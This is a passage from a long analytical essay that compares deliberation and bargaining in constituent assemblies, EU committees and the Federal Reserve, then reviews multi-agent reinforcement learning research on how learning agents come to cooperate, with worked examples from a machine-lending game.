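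Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer made the case for problem-solving in *From Intergovernmental Bargaining to Deliberative Political Processes* (1997). They studied committees on food regulation, partly through interviews, and found that delegates did more than defend fixed national positions. Over time the officials got to know one another, relied on shared scientific evidence and developed common ideas of a good solution. A government that wanted to restrict a foreign product had to justify the restriction in terms the others could accept, such as a danger to health. Joerges and Neyer saw this as a way for states to take account of foreigners who are affected by their decisions but cannot vote in their elections.

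The officials' own descriptions support this picture, but people who negotiate for a living may prefer to describe themselves as problem-solvers. They also meet repeatedly, which gives even a pure bargainer a reason not to mislead the others.

Thomas Gehring explains the same behaviour by the rules under which committees work. In *Institutional Stimulation of Deliberative Decision-Making* (2008), he and Benjamin Kerler argue that institutions can lead even self-interested parties to deliberate by dividing the work between two bodies. The first agrees on general criteria, and its members may bargain hard over them. The second applies those criteria to particular cases. Its members cannot easily trade one case for another or win by refusing to agree, because the decision has to follow from the criteria.

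Suppose a government wants to keep out a sweetener that competes with its own sugar producers. While states are still negotiating the general law, it can offer support on another matter in exchange for a stricter rule. Once the rule allows any sweetener that doesn't endanger health, the government has the same motive but needs evidence of a danger and an argument that other officials can test. Without evidence, even a large country will probably lose.

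The two explanations imply different behaviour if the rules change. If officials have come to regard one another's positions as claims, some of that attitude should last when governments can again trade votes across cases. On Gehring's account, the officials should go back to bargaining. Observing a committee under one set of rules therefore cannot show which explanation is right. Gehring's requires fewer assumptions about the officials, but it does not explain why they apply the criteria honestly when the evidence is ambiguous and a biased reading would be safe.

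For *Most Common When Least Important* (2010), Daniel Naurin surveyed members of working groups in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU legislation. They reported a good deal of discussion on the merits, but it was most common when the least was at stake, so an official who listens openly on a minor technical question may still bargain on a major one.

The European Convention of 2002 and 2003 was an attempt to discuss major questions on their merits. Its 105 members came from governments, parliaments and the Commission, met largely in public and drafted a constitutional treaty for the Union. Paul Magnette and Kalypso Nicolaïdis, in *The European Convention* (2004), describe the result as "bargaining in the shadow of rhetoric". Members had to present their proposals as good for Europe as a whole, which made some purely national demands awkward to voice. But they knew that governments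 would negotiate the final treaty afterwards and that each government could veto it, so they had to consider what governments would accept on the division of power between large and small states. A delegate who did this was using a government's position as tactical information, even if he defended the resulting compromise with impartial reasons.

### Closed doors and published transcripts

Whether a debate is public affects both what people gain by sounding impartial and what they lose by changing their minds. The Federal Convention met in secret. Madison later explained that members who had taken public positions would have felt bound to be consistent, whereas in secret "no man felt himself obliged to retain his opinions" once he no longer believed them. The delegates could also sit as a committee of the whole house and take non-binding preliminary votes.

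The French assembly debated before spectators, who constantly interrupted. Radical deputies insisted on voting by roll call, which allowed people to circulate lists in Paris of deputies who had opposed radical measures. In September 1789 the assembly rejected a second chamber and an absolute royal veto. Elster attributes both defeats largely to deputies' fear for their safety. Speakers in the assembly always appealed to the public interest, but many spoke and voted against their convictions.

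Secrecy also had a drawback. Southern delegates at Philadelphia hardly tried to show that slavery was morally acceptable. Instead, they threatened to leave the Union and pointed out that their states might not ratify a constitution that harmed slaveholders. Elster suggests that they might have had to show more restraint in public. He thinks private argument would be best, but doubts that one can simply choose it, because privacy encourages bargaining and publicity encourages argument. The practical choice is often between bargaining in private and arguing in public, and he does not say which is better in general.

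The two assemblies differed in size as well as publicity. The Convention had 55 members, while the French assembly had about 1,200 and held most of its debates in full session, where, according to *Introducing Constituent Assemblies*, "chaos reigned". An assembly that large might have produced demagogues even if it had met in private.

The assembly that wrote Italy's constitution in 1946 and 1947 worked both in private commissions and in public plenary sessions. Damele describes a motion in the 75-member commission for a short constitution without general programmes. Amintore Fanfani, a Christian Democrat and one of the motion's main sponsors, partly gave way after the Communist leader Palmiro Togliatti defended a more programmatic text. Damele thinks this would have been very difficult in public. But privacy also helped the parties to trade. The Christian Democrats wanted the constitution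 to declare marriage indissoluble, and the left opposed this. Togliatti and Aldo Moro agreed to call the family a "natural society" instead. Each party could interpret the phrase as it liked, and Togliatti told the Communists how to vote so that it would pass.

Naurin tested the supposed benefits of publicity more directly in *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007), a study of business lobbyists. If lobbyists appeal to the public interest only because an audience is watching, they should drop such appeals when they approach officials in private. Naurin found no such civilising effect of publicity in lobbyists' letters to the European Commission, because businesses appealed to wider interests in private as well. A likely explanation is that officials have to defend their decisions to colleagues and superiors, and can't do so by citing a company's wish for higher profits. Having to convince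 someone who must give reasons can thus have some of the effect that Elster attributes to a public audience.

The US Federal Reserve provides a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not arrange but can use almost as if they had. Until October 1993, most members of its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings after preparing the minutes. They then learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts since 1976. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after a delay of about five years.

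Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied the effect in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used a computer model that groups words into topics to measure what each member talked about and how this related to what others said. They compared how much the change in transparency affected newer and more experienced members, because a simple comparison of meetings before and after 1993 would also have picked up the effects of changes in interest rates and the economy. They assumed that newer members had more reason to worry about their reputations.

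The newer members prepared more thoroughly, covering more topics and using more data when the committee discussed the state of the economy. When it moved on to policy, they engaged less with their colleagues and conformed more. The researchers found that newer members' contributions nevertheless influenced later discussion more than before, and judged the overall effect to be positive. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage had earlier found, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals once they knew about the transcripts.

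This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two assemblies, because the committee and its task stayed the same. It confirms Madison's worry that a public record makes people more guarded, although he feared they would refuse to change their minds, and these members became reluctant to disagree. It is less informative about bargaining, because committee members share a legal mandate and divide nothing among themselves. What they hide is mostly doubt or disagreement. A department head who hides how much capacity he needs has a different motive, and publicity might affect him differently.

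### The same words from different motives

At the end of August 1789, before the votes on the veto and the second chamber, three radical French deputies met privately with Jean-Joseph Mounier, who led the moderates. They offered him both the absolute veto and the second chamber. In return, they asked that the king lose his right to dissolve the assembly, that the upper chamber only be able to delay laws, and that conventions meet periodically to revise the constitution. Mounier refused, by his own account because he thought it wrong to make concessions on a matter of principle. Elster reports that later historians believed he refused because he expected to win without conceding anything. His refusal is consistent with both sincerity and overconfident bargaining, and the transcripts of the public debates would not show that an offer had been made.

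Better coding cannot solve this problem, because the words themselves are ambiguous. Observers can look for conduct that would be hard to fake. Elster, quoted by Damele, suggests two signs that a person has really changed his mind. The person may openly disown his earlier view and try to repair decisions based on it, or he may claim to be persuaded by an argument that goes against his interest. Elster does not claim that either sign is infallible. Fanfani, for example, gave up part of a motion he had sponsored, but doing so also helped his party reach a compromise with the Communists.

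Giving up power is a sign that requires a greater sacrifice. In 1791 Robespierre persuaded the French assembly to bar its own members from the next legislature, so that they could not design the constitution to suit themselves. Some historians have dismissed this as populist outbidding. Václav Havel's choice in Czechoslovakia after the fall of communism is harder to explain that way. He favoured electing deputies by majority vote because people could then choose individuals instead of parties, and Elster notes that this system would also have let Havel's movement, Civic Forum, sweep the first free elections. Havel and his advisers chose proportional representation because they wanted all political tendencies in parliament, including the Communists. One of Havel's close collaborators told Elster that they were "winners that accepted a degree of self-limitation".

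The collaborator may have remembered the decision too favourably, and a movement that expected to lose popularity might have chosen the same system to protect itself. Still, Civic Forum gave up seats it could expect to win, and those who gained included a discredited party with little power to demand anything. If Elster's account is right, Havel's group gave weight to its opponents' claim to be represented when it could have ignored them.

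## Simulations: learning agents whose rewards or partners are changed

In a simulation, researchers know each agent's goal because they write the reward it learns from, whereas Elster had to rely on a collaborator's account of what Havel's group wanted. Researchers can also change that reward, or the partners the agent meets, and see whether cooperation follows.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. A learning rule then makes the actions that brought higher rewards more likely.

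### Why independent learners defect

Suppose the two department heads leave the nightly decision about idle machines to software agents, one for each department, and each agent's reward is its own department's payoff. Forecasting's agent lends with probability p and speech recognition's with probability q. With the payoffs of the lending game, forecasting's expected reward is

2pq + 3(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 2q.

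Forecasting's learning rule can change only p. Raising p by 0.1 lowers Forecasting's reward by 0.1 whatever q is, so learning always pushes p down. The other agent's learning pushes q down for the same reason. If both agents start at 1/2, each has an expected reward of 1.5. When both drop to 0.4, each gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.2 from the other's, so each expected reward falls to 1.4. p and q keep falling until neither agent lends and each gets 1.

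Researchers call such learners independent. Each treats the other as part of its environment, and its learning rule doesn't account for the other's learning. Opponent shaping changes the rule so that it does, whereas the methods below change only the agents' rewards or partners.

### Sequential social dilemmas

Lending is a single choice, whereas most real cooperation takes skill and time. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore studied games in which agents must learn a course of behaviour. In one game, Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. They can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed for a set time. Firing earns no points, but removing the rival leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples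 grew back slowly or removal lasted a long time, and less often if apples were plentiful.

Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful agents, trained with plentiful resources, against aggressive agents, trained with scarce ones, and recorded the average scores in a two-by-two table. When the table showed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. In such a sequential social dilemma, "cooperate" and "defect" describe ways of playing the whole game rather than single moves.

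In Gathering, agents that gave more weight to future rewards fired at rivals more readily, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Agents with larger neural networks also defected more, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Some peaceful agents may therefore just not have learned to aim. In a hunting game where cooperation was the harder skill, agents with larger networks cooperated more.

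### A weight on the other's payoff

The most direct remedy is to make each agent learn from its own payoff plus w times the other's. The reward of forecasting's agent becomes

(1 − p + 2q) + w(1 − q + 2p),

and raising p now changes it at a rate of 2w − 1. The agent learns to lend if w is above 1/2, the same threshold at which a kind person would lend.

A company that owns both agents can set both weights. But suppose each head chooses the weight for their own agent and cares only about their department's actual payoff. A weight above 1/2 makes an agent lend every night, whatever the other agent does, so the heads now face the same prisoner's dilemma in choosing the weights. Willis, Du and colleagues raise this objection to built-in prosocial rewards generally in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), and remark that self-interested agents may have no rational reason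 to adopt them.

They propose that agents commit to handing over part of what they actually earn. If each agent keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the other, raising p changes forecasting's reward at a rate of −s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − 3s. Lending increases that reward if s is below 2/3, so each side has to give away more than a third. Willis and colleagues define a dilemma's self-interest level as the largest share that agents can keep while still resolving the dilemma. With n agents this level is never below 1/n, because at that share every agent is in effect working for the group's total (*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, 2025).

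Larger groups may have to share almost everything. In Fischbacher and colleagues' public-goods game, each token returned 0.4 to each of four members, so members who split their transfers evenly would have to keep less than 40 per cent of their earnings. With 20 members and the same total return of 1.6 per token, they would have to keep less than 8 per cent. Willis and colleagues found that the difficulty does not always grow with group size, and depends on who affects whom and who may transfer rewards to whom.

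As with the contract on lending, a self-interested head would sign if the agreement bound her only once both had signed. But someone has to measure the rewards and enforce the transfers.

A transfer can benefit both departments even when only one makes it, so a pure bargainer might offer one. Suppose the head of forecasting commits 55 per cent of her department's payoff to speech recognition and asks for nothing in return. Raising q then changes the reward of speech recognition's agent at a rate of −1 + 2 × 0.55 = 0.1, so that agent learns to lend, while hers still learns to keep its machines. Forecasting earns 3 and retains 1.35, and speech recognition receives 1.65. Each department ends up with more than the 1 it had before.

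### Guilt and envy

Another way to change the reward is to penalise inequality. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula from behavioural economics. For two agents with payoffs r₁ and r₂, the first one's reward is

r₁ − α × max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − β × max(r₁ − r₂, 0).

The weight α stands for envy and β for guilt. With more agents, the formula averages the differences over all the other agents. In the lending game, guilt reduces the exploiter's payoff from 3 to 3 − 3β, which is less than the payoff of 2 for mutual lending if β is above 1/3. Envy reduces the exploited agent's payoff from 0 to −3α. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, and envy makes it harder to leave.

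Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two apple-picking games. In one of them, Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Ordinary learners failed to keep up the cleaning. When all five agents received a guilt signal, two of them regularly cleaned and the group did well. The effect disappeared when the experimenters delayed the signal, which suggests the signal worked largely by giving agents early notice of a harm they would otherwise have been slow to learn about.

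In Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave enough unpicked. A single envious agent among the five could sustain the orchard by fining those who took too much. Each fine took 1 point from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target, and the group lost much of its gains to these fines.

Neither guilt nor envy is attractive to a self-interested designer. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", and guilt worked in Cleanup only if most of the group had it, so a designer who left it out could take advantage of the other agents. Envy does deter defectors, but each designer would prefer somebody else's agent to give up reward to police them. Envy can also be purely destructive. In a two-player test, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer neighbour's uncollected apples, although they gained none themselves.

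### Agents that pay one another

Agents can also reward or penalise one another as they learn. Many such schemes fix the size of these rewards and penalties, and stop working if the game's payoffs change. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) use a prisoner's dilemma that is the lending game with 3 subtracted from every payoff. They calculate that in MATE, an earlier scheme in which agents exchange tokens, a token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile in this game. If all the payoffs grow tenfold, a token of 1 is far too small.

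Their own method, DRIVE, transfers reward between agents according to differences in their rewards. An agent whose latest reward is at least as good as it expected announces that reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the announced reward from its own recent average reward and replies with the difference. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the reply it sent from its own reward.

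In the lending game, a defector announces 3. A partner it has exploited for some time averages 0 and replies −3, so the defector ends with 0 and the partner with 3. Two lenders still get 2 each, and two defectors 1 each. Lending is now better whatever the other agent does, since it brings 2 instead of 0 against a lender and 3 instead of 1 against a defector. This calculation assumes steady exploitation. A defector always ends with its partner's average, so one that defects once against a partner averaging 2 gets just under 2 and loses almost nothing.

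Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times on the prisoner's dilemma, a 12-agent version of Harvest and a coin game. In the coin game, an agent gets 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin has another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in the coin game and Harvest. The researchers then varied the scale of the rewards during training, through steady growth, decay, sudden steps or a fading wave. DRIVE kept its level of cooperation apart from brief dips, while MATE usually deteriorated and sometimes did worse than agents without reward transfers. Inequity aversion failed to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma even with constant rewards, but this is weak evidence against guilt as such, because the guilt weight was 0.05, far below the 1/3 that this game requires.

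DRIVE needs no central authority, but all the designers have to build the same protocol into their agents, and a defector can escape it by never announcing its reward, since it then receives no reply and keeps its 3. Altmann and colleagues argue that silence brings no stable advantage because the agent also forgoes the benefits of the exchange. In the two-player game, however, two cooperators gain nothing from the exchange, so a silent defector gives up nothing at first. It loses its advantage only when its partner, which gets 0 by lending and 1 by keeping, learns to defect as well. In larger groups a single truthful neighbour is enough to penalise a defector, but only if the defector has announced its own gains. Agents can also send false replies, which Altmann and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

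### Why a weight is not an answer

An agent that learns from the other department's payoff as well as its own gives weight to the other's interest, which a pure bargainer does not, but it still does not recognise the other's claims. Suppose speech recognition's agent controls a machine that is worth 3 to its own department tonight and 2 to forecasting. If it weighs both payoffs equally, it keeps the machine, even if speech recognition promised it to forecasting last week. If it gave forecasting's payoff twice the weight of its own, it would hand the machine over, but it would do so with or without the promise. The promise gives forecasting a claim to the machine but does not change the payoffs, so no weight can make the agent take the promise into account.

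If the designer added a penalty for broken promises, she would be deciding in advance that promises count, and the agent would still ignore every reason she had not thought of. To respond to claims, an agent must be able to consider a reason that is new to it and change its behaviour if the reason is good. The agents in these simulations exchange only fines, payments and scores.

### Reputation and gossip

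Reputation can make cooperation worthwhile without any change to the reward, because agents treat a partner according to what they know about it. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted agents to work out for themselves what counts as a good reputation. In their method, COOPER, each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. Before a game, it combines its own scores with those of its neighbours in a social network, which serves as gossip. It uses the result to decide whether to cooperate, then revises its score for the partner based on their last two encounters. Agents learn all these steps only from the game's rewards. The main test was a donation game, in which giving lowers the donor's payoff by 0.3 and raises the recipient's by 0.5.

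The researchers first placed one COOPER agent among nine that followed fixed rules. When the nine defected against anyone with a reputation below 0.5, the COOPER agent cooperated until its reputation passed 0.5, and the others then cooperated with it. If it was well connected, it could also cause cooperation to spread among the others, as its good opinion of them spread.

In a mixed group, the COOPER agent cooperated slightly less with two agents that always cooperated than with those that would have retaliated. Song and colleagues think it did not exploit the two completely because other agents would have found out. A pure bargainer would also give least to those that never withhold anything. A self-interested designer could therefore adopt COOPER without hesitation.

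Ten COOPER agents learning together in a network with a few well-connected members cooperated 73 per cent of the time. With the same amount of training, groups of 30 cooperated 40 per cent of the time and groups of 60 cooperated 34 per cent. Cooperation among ten agents fell to 38 per cent if they all began with a perfect reputation. These figures assume honest gossip. When Song and colleagues allowed agents to manipulate what they passed on, cooperation among ten fell to 47 per cent. A designer willing to use COOPER still has a motive to let her agent lie in this way, so someone else would have to keep the gossip honest.

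Agents in a fully connected network learned an unusual norm. In Song and colleagues' simplified version, an agent cooperates if its partner's score is above −0.3 and defects if that score is below −0.6. Cooperating with a partner lowers the partner's score by 1, and defecting raises it by 1. Two agents that start at 0 therefore both cooperate in one round, both defect in the next, and continue alternating. Their average payoff is 0.1 per round, half of what they would get by always cooperating.

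Song and colleagues call this policy an equilibrium. They consider an agent that defects once out of turn, gains 0.5, and then loses 0.3 in the next round by cooperating while its partner defects. Its total of 0.2 is the same as if it had followed the norm. But an agent that always defects does better. Under the stated rules, the partner's score for it depends only on the partner's own moves, so the partner keeps alternating. The defector gains 0.5 every second round, an average of 0.25 per round, while the partner loses an average of 0.15. The norm does not protect the partner, though the partner might learn to respond with further training.

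### Who meets whom, and what they know

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, studied groups of 32 learning agents without gossip. Each agent played the prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours in a network and saw only the opponent's previous move. The payoffs favoured cooperation, since a cooperator gave its opponent five times what it gave up. Against a tit-for-tat player, an agent would do better by always cooperating than by defecting if it valued the next round at more than a fifth of the present one.

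Dense networks nevertheless led to defection. In networks with random links, most groups ended in complete mutual defection once more than about a fifth of the possible links existed. Son and colleagues explain that an agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same kind of opponent twice in a row, which has much the same effect as making future rounds less likely. In another type of network, they kept the number of links constant and rewired some at random. Defection was again more common when paths between agents were shorter, presumably because it spread through the group faster.

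Song and colleagues suspect the opposite for their own agents, that larger groups cooperated less because their longer paths slowed down gossip. Both explanations may be right, since short paths can spread defection as well as news of it. But Song and colleagues changed group size and path length together, so their experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

In a further experiment, Son and colleagues let agents choose their partners. This helped mutual cooperation spread, because cooperators could seek each other out and defectors often chose partners that retaliated. Cooperation took longer to spread when agents could see an opponent's last five or ten moves instead of only the last one. With the longer record, defectors could tell unconditional cooperators from retaliators and pick the easier targets.

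Showing agents who their opponent was reduced cooperation more. When they saw only one past move, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent of encounters. A defector then only had to learn to exploit the one agent it had chosen, while a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against each of several exploiters separately. When agents also saw five or ten past moves, they relied less on identity, and mutual cooperation rose above 50 per cent. The platform's operator has to make these choices, because the designer of one agent cannot decide whom the other agents meet or what they see, and the designer of a defector would want opponents to be identifiable and their records short.

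## Simulations: agents that anticipate how others learn

Opponent shaping modifies the learning rule of an independent learner. The agent still learns from its own payoff, but the rule also accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other agent will learn next.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, presented the first such method, LOLA. An agent's strategy depends on parameters, the numbers that learning adjusts. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An independent learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁, as if θ₂ would stay the same. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take a learning step of its own,

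Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂,

where η is the size of the step. It tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after that step, which for small steps is about V₁ + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂. Foerster and colleagues differentiate this expression with respect to θ₁, leaving out any effect of θ₁ on the last factor. The LOLA agent then changes θ₁ in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

An independent learner follows only the first term. The second, the shaping term, is the product of how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 changes and how much influence agent 1 has over that change.

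In a single round of the lending game, the parameters are the probabilities of lending, p for forecasting's agent and q for speech recognition's, with V₁ = 1 − p + 2q and V₂ = 1 − q + 2p. Forecasting would gain from a higher q, since ∂V₁/∂q is 2. But speech recognition's agent loses 1 by lending whatever p is (∂V₂/∂q = −1), so ∂²V₂/∂p∂q is 0 and the shaping term disappears. Forecasting's agent therefore can't influence what speech recognition's agent learns, and both learn to defect. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the shaping term is −η(4 − p), which pushes the agent harder towards defection.

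Repetition changes this because a strategy can then respond to past moves. Suppose the game lasts for many nights, and forecasting's agent lends with probability a if the other agent lent the night before and with probability b if it did not. To keep the example simple, let speech recognition's agent lend with the same probability q every night. Its average payoff is

V₂ = 1 − q + 2[b + (a − b)q],

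and raising q changes this at a rate of 2(a − b) − 1. Forecasting's agent now has some influence, because a higher a makes lending more attractive to the other agent and a higher b makes it less attractive. The shaping term is 2η(2 − a + b) for a, and the same amount with a minus sign for b.

Suppose a, b and q all start at 1/2 and η is 0.4. An independent learner would lower both a and b at a rate of 0.5. The shaping term adds 1.6 to a's rate of change and subtracts 1.6 from b's, so a rises at 1.1 and b falls at 2.1. The strategy moves towards tit-for-tat, and once a exceeds b by more than 1/2, the other agent learns to lend.

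The result can be unfair. Once q reaches 1 and b reaches 0, a changes at a rate of −1 + 0.8(2 − a) and settles at 0.75. Forecasting then averages 2.25 and speech recognition 1.5, which is extortion. If η were 0.5 or more, a would rise to 1 and each would get 2. So forecasting's agent becomes more generous the faster it assumes the other learns. It can keep the larger share at η = 0.4 because speech recognition's agent, in this example, cannot respond to past moves and so cannot pressure forecasting in return.

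### A learning rule that a selfish designer would choose

Foerster and colleagues let both agents respond to the previous round. Their payoffs were 3 lower than those of the lending game, so the figures here have 3 added. In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94 per round and played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, while pairs of independent learners averaged 1.02. LOLA pairs averaged 1.83 when they had to estimate the update from sampled games. In the coin game, independent learners took every coin they could reach, while LOLA agents mostly left the other agent's coins alone. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour, falling to about 60 per cent when they had to infer the other agent's strategy from its moves.

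The researchers also paired the two learning rules with each other.

| First agent's payoff, second agent's payoff | Second learns independently | Second uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **First learns independently** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| **First uses LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

A department head who chooses a learning rule for her agent does better with LOLA whatever the other head chooses. Unlike the choice of prosocial weights in the earlier simulations, this choice does not leave the heads in a prisoner's dilemma. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), which presents a later refinement of the method, concludes from LOLA's success that self-interested agents can reach the best joint outcome with the right learning rule.

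In these simulations, designers gained nothing by trying to look one step further than each other. An agent that expected its partner to use LOLA, and tried to shape it accordingly, got 1.83 while the LOLA agent got 1.86. Both did worse than two ordinary LOLA agents. But Foerster and colleagues tried only small, gradient-based changes of strategy, and they warn that a wider search might find ways to exploit LOLA.

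Another problem with LOLA is that when both agents use it, each wrongly assumes the other is an independent learner. In *COLA* (2022), Timon Willi and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. Their method trains a neural network to find a pair of updates in which each agent's assumption about the other is correct.

### Longer horizons and cheaper updates

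LOLA requires the other agent's payoffs and learning rule, and it looks only one update ahead. Christopher Lu and colleagues removed both restrictions in 2022 with model-free opponent shaping, or M-FOS. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, explain that M-FOS treats the whole learning process as a larger game. An inner agent plays several episodes with a partner that updates its strategy after each one. An outer agent sets the inner agent's strategy and learns from the total payoff over all the episodes. It can therefore discover by trial and error that taking a loss now will change the partner's strategy in a way that earns the inner agent more later. SHAPER, from 2024, does the same with a single network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

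Neither change ensures that two shapers will cooperate when they meet. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with learning-aware policy gradients, which also let an agent learn over several of its partner's updates. They trained such agents in a mixed population of independent learners and other shapers. The independent learners gave the agents a reason to learn extortion, but the agents then learned to cooperate by playing against other shapers.

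Advantage Alignment, which Juan Agustin Duque and colleagues introduced, is a cheaper way to do what LOLA does. LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large language models. Advantage Alignment uses only each agent's advantages, meaning how much better an action turned out for that agent than it could have expected on average. As Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, present it, agent 1 reinforces its action at time t in proportion to

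A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [sum over earlier times k of γ^(t−k) × A₁(k)],

where A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages, γ discounts by time and β sets the strength of the shaping. If agent 1 has recently done well, it reinforces actions that benefit agent 2. If it has done badly, it reinforces actions that hurt agent 2.

Suppose both department agents lend half of the time. If forecasting lends tonight, tonight's payoff is 0.5 below average for forecasting and 1 above average for speech recognition. If speech recognition lent last night, forecasting was 1 better off than expected. When the constants give that gain full weight, it is multiplied by speech recognition's gain tonight, so lending scores −0.5 + 1 × 1 = 0.5 and becomes more likely. If speech recognition kept its machines, lending scores −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 and becomes less likely, so the rule nearly builds in reciprocity.

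### Does cooperation grow out of extortion?

Agents may not need a special learning rule to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary self-interested learners on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each learner played half of its games against another learner and half against simple agents, whose probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round was chosen at random. The learners could remember the whole game but did not know which kind of partner they faced. The researchers tried a standard learning method, A2C, and one of their own, which trains a network to predict the course of play and simulates the next 15 rounds before each move. The learners came to cooperate with each other under both methods, over ten runs of each.

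Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps. First, an agent that meets many kinds of partner learns to identify its partner's kind during the game and play the best reply. Second, this makes it vulnerable to extortion, because the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate. Third, when two such agents meet, each tries to extort the other and partly gives in, and further training strengthens the resulting cooperation.

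They tested each step separately. An agent trained only against the simple partners did adapt to new ones within a game. When they froze that agent and trained a second one against it, the second learned to take the larger share. Their payoffs are 1 lower than those of the lending game. With 1 added back, the extorting agent earned about 1.9 per round with the researchers' own method and 2.25 with A2C, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. They then trained two extorting agents against each other, and both moved towards cooperation.

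In this last step, lending can rise on both sides if both agents offer an incentive to lend and both respond to it. An extortioner who lends four times out of five after the other has lent still makes lending worthwhile. This seems to contradict the theory of extortion, in which two extortioners get only 1 each because neither lends first, but the extortioners in that theory follow fixed strategies and don't respond to incentives.

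The evidence that cooperation requires vulnerability to extortion is weaker. In one comparison, the learners knew from the start of each game whom they were facing. In another, they played without the simple partners. Both times they ended in mutual defection, but both changes removed more than the vulnerability. A learner that knows it faces another learner can keep a separate strategy for that case, and one that never meets the simple partners may never find a partner that rewards cooperation. Perhaps the learners cooperated in the original setting partly because an unknown partner might have been a reciprocator. A more direct test would make the agents hard to extort without changing their ability to identify partners, for example by penalising them for earning less than the other. If they still learned to cooperate, extortion could not be essential.

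The step from mutual extortion to cooperation is also unreliable. Pairs of extorting A2C agents first moved towards cooperation, but some fell back into defection as training continued. A2C agents in the mixed population settled on cooperation, so the simple partners may be needed to maintain cooperation as well as start it.

### Predicting the other's response

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), the agent predicts how its partner will respond to each action it might take, but does not model how the partner learns. For each action, the agent estimates the long-run value to itself and what the outcome would be worth to it in the partner's place. Its cooperative strategy maximises its own value plus a multiple of the partner's, while its defecting strategy subtracts a multiple instead. The agent starts by cooperating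 and keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what a cooperative partner would have done. If the total passes a threshold, it defects for a set number of steps and then cooperates again.

The researchers compared the method with six others, with five runs each. Two agents with the cooperative strategy reached the highest joint payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and two other simple games. None of the six other methods did so reliably, including QMIX, which learns from the sum of both agents' rewards. But an agent that only cooperated was easy to exploit. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it earned 0.7 per round against a standard self-interested learner, which earned 3.7. When the agent could switch to defection, the pair earned 5.99 out of a possible 6 in total, so the standard learner had learned to cooperate. Two standard learners earned 2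 in total.

Punishment was less useful in a two-player version of Cleanup, where agents can also "zap" each other out of play for five rounds. The switching agent attempted 60,000 zaps while training with a standard learner, compared with 11,000 for two cooperative agents. Its partner cleaned slightly more waste than when two standard learners played together. The pair's total reward was 16, compared with 18 when a purely cooperative agent played with a standard learner and 14 for two standard learners, but the margins of error are too wide to rank the three with confidence.

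An agent that imagines itself in the other's place still judges outcomes by its own values, so it does not fully consider the other's claim. If a borrowed machine is worth 2 to forecasting and 10 to speech recognition, forecasting's agent counts speech recognition's gain as 2. This worked well enough in games where the two sides had different payoffs but ranked the outcomes in the same order. It would mislead an agent whose partner wanted something quite different.

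### Discovered rules and unfamiliar partners

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a computer to search for the learning rule. In their method, DUOS, a neural network adjusts the agent's strategy after each match based on what happened in it. They trained the network to make the agent earn as much as possible over 100 matches, mostly against independent learners and copies of itself. Once trained, the network needs no access to the other agent's payoffs, strategy or learning rule.

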